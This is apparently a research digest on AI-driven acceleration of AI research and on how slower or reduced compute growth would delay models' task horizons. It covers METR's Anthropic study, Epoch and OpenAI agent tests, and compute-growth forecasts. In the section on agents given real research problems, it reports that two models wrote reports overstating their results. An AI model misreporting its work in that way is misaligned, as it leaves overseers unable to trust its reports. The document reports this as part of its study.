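| Weight of labor in research | Yearly growth of research inputs | r | Threshold | Progress on fixed chips |
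|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3.2-fold | 2.0 | 3.0 | Fades |
| 55% | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 1.8 | Accelerates |
| 100% | 2.3-fold | 2.8 | 1.0 | Accelerates |

Ho's interval for efficiency gains, 2- to 50-fold a year, adds to the uncertainty. With that interval, r in the first row could be anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4.

Scale-dependent algorithms also inflate r, because part of the measured gain came from using new methods with more compute, which a lab with a fixed supply of chips couldn't do. In Davidson's made-up example, holding compute at the previous year's level removes 24% of the measured progress. The same correction would lower r in the middle row from 2.2 to 1.7, just below the threshold. Davidson considers the effect too small to slow an explosion significantly.

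Below the threshold, AI researchers can still help a lab whose compute is growing. If r is 1, labor has a weight of one-third, and AI does all of that labor, then in the steady state algorithmic efficiency grows 1.5 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale, because each gain adds to the supply of agents. But if compute growth halves, algorithmic progress eventually halves too, and only a lab above the threshold could keep accelerating without more chips.

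### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of whether AI is already speeding up AI research covers only Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees spent August 12 to October 29, 2026, at the company. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

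METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Adding newer internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the difference. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

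Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on less clearly defined work.

The evidence about the cause is weaker. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors helped start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role, that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and that AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which some employees put their speedup as high as 12-fold.

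Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, which would be especially useful for judging the effects of a compute shortage.

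The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra argues from METR's report that Anthropic has already passed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's reviewers considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July 15, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

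### From a doubling to a tenfold gain in labor

Cotra argues that if AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labor by much more than two. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units without faster growth in compute, algorithms have to contribute three, so algorithmic progress must triple. If labor and experiment compute matter equally to research, labor must rise ninefold, the square of three. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause, Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold increase in labor.

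The gain in labor also has to keep growing, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra therefore puts the current gain at roughly tenfold, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. A team of ten would do less in that time, because its members have to coordinate.

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied the same demanding standard to an earlier claim by Anthropic. By that standard, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic valued having its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it. Greenblatt thought a gain that large very unlikely at the time. According to Mowshowitz, he also expected AI to speed up overall progress in 2026 by only 1.15- to 1.3-fold, so METR's estimate surprised even a close observer.

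Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. If agents make researchers three times as productive, each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable, and a sensible company will buy about three times as many. Research then goes three times as fast, but under Greenblatt's formula only 55% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from labor. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of the argument, splits the credit into 44% for AI, 36% for experiment compute and 20% for other causes. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute.

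One researcher METR interviewed said they were limited by ideas and compute but no longer by code. That fits Tadepalli's account, but the split of credit between AI and compute assumes that Anthropic can always get more compute at the same price. If it has to take chips from customers or training runs, it will add fewer chips, and AI deserves more of the credit. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches METR's 80% only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

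The dispute matters for a slowdown because a lab short of chips would lose the part of the gain that depends on buying more of them. If labor tripled but experiment compute stayed the same, research would go 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55), not three times. In Cotra's units, algorithms would contribute 1.8 units of progress a year instead of three. Even if training compute stopped growing, that would nearly replace the two units that compute and algorithms used to provide together. This would hold only at first, because later ideas would be harder and need still more labor.

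### A late gain from reinforcement learning?

After METR published its report, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist proposed an explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers, in a thread begun two years earlier (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024). The argument starts from the industry-wide speed-up of 2024. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled its pace around then, but only because OpenAI's models improved faster and took the lead. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when public data show a change of about the same size.

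On this account, each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, and Anthropic did so about a year after OpenAI. Hardly anyone attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because agents were too weak in 2024. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, so a similar doubling of its pace was enough to put it ahead. The industry's best models are not improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024, as they should be if AI assistance had caused a second doubling.

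In its report, METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but its 80% estimate concerns the pace in October 2026. A gain that began with reinforcement learning could have continued because of AI assistance. But Anthropic redacted the reasons for thinking so, so nostalgebraist's explanation is hard to dismiss.

OpenAI's data are harder to reconcile with the idea that each company sped up only once. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026, long after the company moved to reasoning models. However, pretraining accounts for only part of a model's ability, and larger training runs could have caused the change.

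A single gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic's scores on a steeper straight line, at least until that method's share of compute stops rising, while AI assistance that feeds on itself should make the line curve upward. The latest score fits the straight line better, though one score can't rule out a gentle curve. In December, Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an unreleased Anthropic model had reached 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. A commenter calculated that the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have led to about 185 by mid-November.

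The speed-up may also be partly a sudden jump. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found a good fit with a sudden gain from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A company can get such a jump by training a bigger model, without speeding up its research.

### Agents given real research problems

Agents given a whole research problem have done worse in tests than the index would suggest. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, even though they knew of the human method.

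*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) gave agents two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. These studies suggest that agents had trouble with the scientific part of the work even when they could write all the code. However, the studies cover only three problems in total, and Epoch's two main models are no longer the best available.

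METR's November tests also support this, since its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as another example of work that is hard to improve with reinforcement learning.

Coding has improved much faster. Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

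AI agents are weaker at judging which experiments are worth running than at coding, but good judgment is more valuable to a lab short of compute. It reduces the number of chips the lab needs, whereas faster coding produces more experiments that each need chips. So far, agents have mostly increased the demand for experiment compute.

### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments would suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March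 2028.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. According to Udinmwen, who gives its main figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

A success rate of 46% on two- to four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on benchmark-style tasks is 40 hours, more than ten times as long. The "few days" in OpenAI's September announcement therefore probably refers to tasks that agents can sometimes do with direction, rather than tasks they complete alone half the time.

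The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam used benchmark scores to estimate the best models' 80% horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times the figure in Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, so those horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. It is fairer to compare benchmark estimates with internal results for the same models, which reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

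Some of the remaining gap may reflect how people measure task length. In an early METR test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI times tasks by what its own researchers would need, a task it counts as 12 minutes might take a newcomer one to four hours. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold.

The internal figures could also be lower because some tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses in an addendum. A benchmark would normally leave such tasks out. Suppose an agent can't complete 15% of the requests of a given length because it lacks a password or the data don't exist. If it completes 90% of the rest, it succeeds on 77% overall, so its 80% horizon is shorter than that length.

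Even so, the internal figures are the better guide to how much research labor agents supply, because real research includes unclear requests and missing data. Suppose an agent completes a researcher's three-hour task 46% of the time, checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. The average time is then 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or 2.1 hours, so the researcher works 1.4 times as fast. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, the average would be 0.8 hours, and the researcher would work nearly four times as fast.

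The tenfold gain Cotra estimates would require much more. Even if agents worked instantly and never failed, they would have to do 90% of researchers' work, including meetings and deciding what to try next. Anthropic's agents may be better than OpenAI's, and making several attempts at a task can raise the success rate when a program checks the answers. But OpenAI's figures make a tenfold gain hard to believe for research as a whole.

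*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) uses the same OpenAI report to question METR's conclusion. From July to November, researchers' use of coding agents rose about tenfold and the code changed per contributor rose about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a large gain too, since its models are not far behind Anthropic's.

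A shortage of chips for experiments would produce the same pattern. Researchers with eight times as much code but little more compute per person can't run eight times as many tests. They might be running larger or better-chosen tests, which wouldn't show up in a count. Checking this would require OpenAI to publish how much compute its experiments use and how often they lead to an improvement.

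## How long would slower compute growth delay longer tasks?

According to Whitfill and colleagues, if compute growth halved permanently, the growth of time horizons would eventually halve too. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, each doubling would then take 14 months. They derive this by combining the horizon elasticity with the law of idea production, which links progress in algorithms to the compute available for experiments.

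### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation starts by assuming that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

horizon = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Taking logarithms and following both sides over time gives

horizon growth = elasticity × (growth of C + growth of A)

The elasticity is the slope of F on a plot with logarithmic axes. Nothing so far requires the slope to stay the same as compute grows.

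The next step replaces the growth of A. If experiment compute E is the only input to research and grows steadily, the law of idea production implies that efficiency eventually grows at λ / β times the rate of E. Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Therefore

horizon growth = elasticity × (growth of C + (λ / β) × growth of E)

Finally, suppose developers always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as total development compute, so

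horizon growth = elasticity × (1 + λ / β) × growth of development compute

Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Since λ and β are constants, the elasticity must have been steady too. Horizon growth is therefore a fixed multiple of compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

The estimates from Llama and Qwen give a multiple of about 0.88. The elasticity is 0.454, and λ / β is 0.94 (1.265 / 1.35) if experiment compute grew as fast as training compute. Doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by 37%. Doubling all development compute lengthens it by 84% once research has had time to respond.

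The forecasts don't depend on either of those estimates. Whitfill and colleagues need only the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth, which they take from OpenAI's record and multiply by future compute growth. An error in the elasticity would change how much past horizon growth they credit to algorithms, but not the forecast delay. The forecasts assume that the ratio stays constant after 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that past data can't guarantee this.

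### What has to hold

The most contestable assumption is that experiment compute is the only input to research. This rules out a software intelligence explosion, because adding human or AI labor would not speed up research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model applies only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

They also assume that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately when compute growth changes. If λ is 1, any gap between the actual and steady rates of algorithmic progress would halve in about six months at the growth rates of 2019 to 2025. The gap closes at a speed proportional to compute growth, so if compute growth halved, halving the gap would take about a year. The equations also leave out the time developers need to turn a new idea into a finished model.

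A developer could soften a slowdown by changing the otherwise fixed split of compute between training and experiments. Suppose a company that uses 10% of its development compute for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, raises that share to 40%. Final runs become four times as large, which lengthens the horizon 1.88-fold. Experiment compute falls by a third, which eventually reduces that longer horizon by 16%. The net gain is about 1.6-fold, equal to nine months of progress at a 14-month doubling time. The company can't repeat this for long, because the share can't exceed 100% and the loss from running fewer experiments grows as the share rises.

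### If compute growth halves or stops

From 2019 to 2025, the growth rates were 1.35 a year for training compute and 1.265 a year for algorithmic efficiency. The table shows the time horizon's doubling time at different rates of compute growth. One column assumes algorithms keep improving at their old pace, and the other assumes their improvement slows in proportion to compute growth.

| Growth of compute | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow in proportion |
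|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (3.9-fold a year) | 7 months | 7 months |
| Halved (2-fold a year) | 9.4 months | 14 months |
| Stopped | 14.5 months | Growth fades towards zero |

For the first entry in the second row, horizon growth is 0.454 × (0.675 + 1.265), or 0.88 a year. Dividing 0.69 by 0.88 gives a doubling time of 0.79 years, or 9.4 months. If algorithmic growth also halves, the sum in brackets is half its original value, so the doubling time is twice as long.

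Under the law of idea production, these two columns show the start and end of the same slowdown. When compute growth halves, algorithms at first keep improving at their old pace, so the doubling time initially rises to 9.4 months. With λ at 1, it reaches 12 months after one year and 13 after two, then approaches 14. Someone who checked the trend a few months into a slowdown would therefore underestimate its full effect.

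The difference between the columns is much larger if compute stops growing. Developers would still have a fixed amount of compute for experiments every year, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. With λ at 1, the time horizon would grow by a factor of

(1 + 1.35 × years)^0.43

The horizon would take three years to double and about 15 more to double again. After five years, it would be 2.4 times its starting length. It would be 18 times its starting length if algorithms kept improving at their old pace, and almost 400 times if the horizon kept doubling every seven months.

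OpenAI's current spending plan and power targets imply that compute growth will slow by about half. A complete stop is much less likely without a legal limit.

### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate planned for 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

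| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | About 7 years |

They call the scenario mainly illustrative. They released an online tool that converts any path of compute, in FLOP or dollars, into a path for the time horizon.

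Slower compute growth delays longer tasks more because more of the doublings they need happen after the slowdown begins. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours and an 80% horizon of five hours when the doubling time rises from seven months to 14.

| Milestone | Doublings needed | Wait on the old trend | Wait after the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% | 1 | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months |
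| 160 hours at 50% | 3 | 21 months | 42 months | 21 months |
| 160 hours at 80% | 5 | 35 months | 70 months | 35 months |
| 640 hours at 50% | 5 | 35 months | 70 months | 35 months |

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect on the delay as requiring a longer task. The 80% horizon starts two doublings behind the 50% horizon, so reaching 160 hours at 80% takes as long as reaching 640 hours at 50%. The slowdown does not delay milestones that models reach before it begins.

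The published delays also suggest how severe the assumed slowdown was. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, and its delay is two years longer. An 80% horizon is two to 2.6 doublings shorter than a 50% horizon, and moving from 50% to 80% adds another three years to the delay. Each further doubling therefore takes 12 to 18 months longer than the usual seven, but only roughly, because the published delays are rounded. That puts the doubling time at around 22 months, which corresponds to compute growth of about 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI's newer spending plan implies about twofold growth a year, which by the same method would give a doubling time of 12 to 14 months and much shorter delays.

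### Are the longest tasks really so far away?

The growing delays depend on the assumption that each doubling of task length is equally hard. Cotra doubts that this holds beyond a few weeks of work. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a year-long one nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage others by splitting a large project into pieces and keeping records, so that no agent needed to remember the whole project.

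On that view, the time horizon might grow from two weeks to a year with much less extra compute than the elasticity implies, and a slowdown that began after models passed two weeks would cause little delay. Cotra expects the approach to partly fail, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run and can keep doing tedious work, so they could do far more planning and documentation than human teams do.

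OpenAI's and Google's internal data suggest a longer delay for everyday research than for benchmark tasks. On Naam's figures for September 2026, the best models' 80% horizon on benchmark-style tasks is 26.7 hours, and OpenAI's internal figure is about 12 minutes. Reaching a working month would take 2.6 more doublings from the first and 9.7 from the second. If a slowdown added seven months to each doubling, month-long tasks would arrive about a year and a half late on benchmarks and more than five and a half years late in OpenAI's own work. This calculation assumes the same doubling time for both horizons, although OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly.

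### Diminishing returns and human researchers

The results for Llama and Qwen levelled off slightly at the high end, so Whitfill and colleagues repeated the forecast with an elasticity that falls as compute grows. They assumed that final training runs use a tenth of development compute, and chose the λ / β that best fit OpenAI's past horizons. This forecast raised the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

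The change is large because a lower elasticity raises the compute needed for every later milestone. Doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much effective compute at an elasticity of 0.454, but ten times as much at 0.3. Developers wait longer for each of those increases when compute grows slowly, so slower growth causes a longer delay if returns diminish. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase.

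Adding human researchers shortens the delay, but not by much. In this version, researchers have a weight of 0.67 in research and compute has 0.33, λ / β is 0.95, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.47) regardless of what happens to compute. Horizon growth is then proportional to

(1 + 0.95 × 0.33) × compute growth + 0.95 × 0.67 × staff growth

With compute growth at 1.35, the first term is 1.77 and the second is 0.30, for a total of 2.07. Halving compute growth removes 0.89, or 43% of the total. Whitfill and colleagues give the drop as about 45%, but with their other inputs, that would require compute to have been growing nearly eightfold a year. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. A 43% drop lengthens a seven-month doubling time to about 12 months, compared with 14 when compute is the only input.

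Faster growth in staff would offset more of the slowdown. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 2.3-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by 38%. If growth in compute and staff slows together, horizon growth would fall by the full 50%.

AI agents could shorten the delay by adding labor. Suppose effective labor grew tenfold a year while compute growth halved. The doubling time would be 7.8 months if labor had a weight of two-thirds, and ten months if the weight were one-third. In the first case, AI labor would make up for nearly all of the slowdown. But agents need chips, so once the supply of chips stopped keeping up, tenfold growth would have to come mostly from better agents.

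### A sudden tenfold cut

A government order or the loss of a data center could instead cut a developer's compute. A 2026 analysis using a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, estimates that a tenfold cut would slow AI progress by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

The estimate compares two companies at the same level of AI capability. One keeps its compute constant, while the other loses 90% of its compute and then stays at that level. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. A gain in capability that takes the first company one year takes the second about six. Companies today are also adding compute, so the second company's progress would be more than six times slower than today's.

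Whitfill and colleagues' formula doesn't work for a sudden cut in training compute. It implies that a 90% cut would shorten the time horizon by 65%, but the company would still have its best model, and could keep training it and use it for research.

The simplest fix is to count all the training compute a company has ever used, since that total doesn't fall when the company cuts its compute. But multiplying the total by today's algorithmic efficiency treats old training runs as if they had used newer methods. The AI Futures analysis avoids this by applying each new algorithm only to compute used after the algorithm exists.

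Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute with algorithms of efficiency 1, for an effective total of 100. Its supply then falls from 100 units a year to 10, just as its researchers find methods that are ten times as efficient.

| Method of counting | Effective compute one year later |
|---|---|
| New methods apply to all 110 units | 110 × 10 = 1,100 |
| New methods apply only to the ten new units | 100 + 10 × 10 = 200 |

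The first method gives the company an elevenfold gain, although it did very little new training. The second gives a twofold gain, which is more realistic because a company has to use compute with a new training method to benefit from it. Without the cut, the company would have reached 1,100 (100 + 100 × 10) by the second method.

The distinction matters less while compute grows quickly. When a company's compute grows fourfold a year, it has used three-quarters of its all-time total in the past 12 months, so relatively little of that total predates the latest algorithms.

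### Why six times and not ten?

Right after the cut, the company adds effective compute at a tenth of its old rate. Its researchers keep finding better algorithms, though more slowly, and each improvement makes the remaining compute more useful. The pace of progress recovers until effective compute grows at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency.

Let N be the eventual slowdown. At any given level of capability, the company with less compute has spent N times as long getting there, and has algorithms 10 / N times as efficient as the other company had at that level. With N at 6, they are about 1.7 times as efficient. But the company has also used up more of the easy ideas, which makes further improvements harder to find. If the cut reduces research effort k-fold, the slowdown satisfies

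N = k × (10 / N)^β

Suppose a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor k of 3.2, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 1.25. Then the slowdown, N, is 6. If ideas didn't get harder to find, β would be zero and the slowdown would equal k, or 3.2. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, better algorithms would barely help and the slowdown would approach ten.

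The estimate is uncertain mainly because the current rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Another important input, how strongly that progress depends on experiment compute, comes from a poll of AI researchers. The timing of the cut makes little difference. In the simulations, the median slowdown was about five if the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, when human labor still matters more.

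The analysis may be too optimistic about the company that loses compute. It treats all training as one continuous run, so none of the compute the company has already used is wasted. Developers sometimes have to restart training to use a new model design, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips.

If the sixfold slowdown carries over to time horizons, each doubling would take years. At 2019–2025 rates, the horizon would double every 14.5 months if compute were frozen and algorithms kept improving at the same pace. A sixfold slowdown would stretch that to more than seven years. If faster algorithmic progress explains the whole speed-up since 2024, the horizon would double every 4.9 months with compute frozen and every 29 months after a compute cut. A company that rebuilt its compute supply would recover much sooner.

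### Horizons have outrun the forecast

GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours, in November 2026, is well ahead of the forecast. Even with no slowdown in compute growth, the seven-month doubling trend would have taken until October 2027 to reach 40 hours, starting from o3's two hours in April 2025. Some people close to the measurements still expected faster progress. In March 2026, Cotra guessed that agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of the year.

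The 40-hour figure is uncertain because, as Faisal reports, METR's human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. If those times were too long by a factor of 2.3, the systematic error ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon would be about 17 hours, still slightly above the 13 hours that the old trend implies for November 2026.

A working month of 167 hours is about two doublings from 40 hours. The table shows when models would complete tasks of that length with 50% reliability under four assumptions.

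| Doubling time from November 2026 | One-month tasks at 50% |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (the recent pace continues) | Mid-2027 |
| 7.2 months (the recent pace halves) | Early 2028 |
| 7 months (growth returns to the old trend) | Early 2028 |
| 14 months (growth returns to the old trend and then halves) | Spring 2029 |

Even the last row, which assumes an immediate severe slowdown, gives a date about four years before 2033. If the true horizon is 17 hours, that date moves to the second half of 2030. If compute growth doesn't slow until 2028, as OpenAI's 2025 plan implied, the slowdown would barely delay month-long tasks, because in the first three rows AI reaches them before it starts or within weeks of its start. The large delays would then affect tasks of many months, higher reliability and work that is less like the benchmarks.

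### Which assumptions are in trouble?

The most doubtful assumption is that the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth is constant. For the old ratio to hold at the 3.6-month horizon doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues found, development compute would have to grow 10- to 14-fold a year, depending on whether the ratio comes from OpenAI's data or from the wider set of models. The leading labs' spending suggests that it is growing four- to fivefold a year.

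A higher ratio doesn't by itself mean that horizon growth is no longer proportional to compute growth. If reinforcement learning permanently raised the elasticity, halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth, so horizons would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. If the speed-up came from a one-time gain, the ratio will fall again as that gain runs out. Horizon data up to 2026 fit both accounts, but the two accounts lead to very different forecasts of the effect of slower compute growth.

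The variant with diminishing returns has done worse. It predicts that steady compute growth produces ever slower growth in task length, but that growth sped up. Returns to pretraining could still be diminishing if better post-training is hiding the effect, but the projected seven-year delay for one-week tasks is much less credible now that a model has reached that length.

METR guesses that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If that is right, labor matters more than the main forecast assumes, because the forecast treats experiment compute as the only research input. But faster growth in experiment compute could explain part of the acceleration.

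The central claim, that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, is untested because compute growth at the leading labs hadn't slowed as of November 2026. Forecasts of what happens in a slowdown, including the tenfold-cut estimate, can't be checked yet for the same reason. A lab that lost most of its chips and published its results afterwards would provide a test, but if it trailed the leaders, copying them could hide much of the damage.

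It is also unknown whether a software intelligence explosion would begin before compute growth slows. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. Agents' poor results on open-ended research problems are a reason to doubt those dates. But if the dates are roughly right, an explosion could begin before the slowdown. The proportional forecast is based on the assumption that there is no explosion, so it would then no longer apply.
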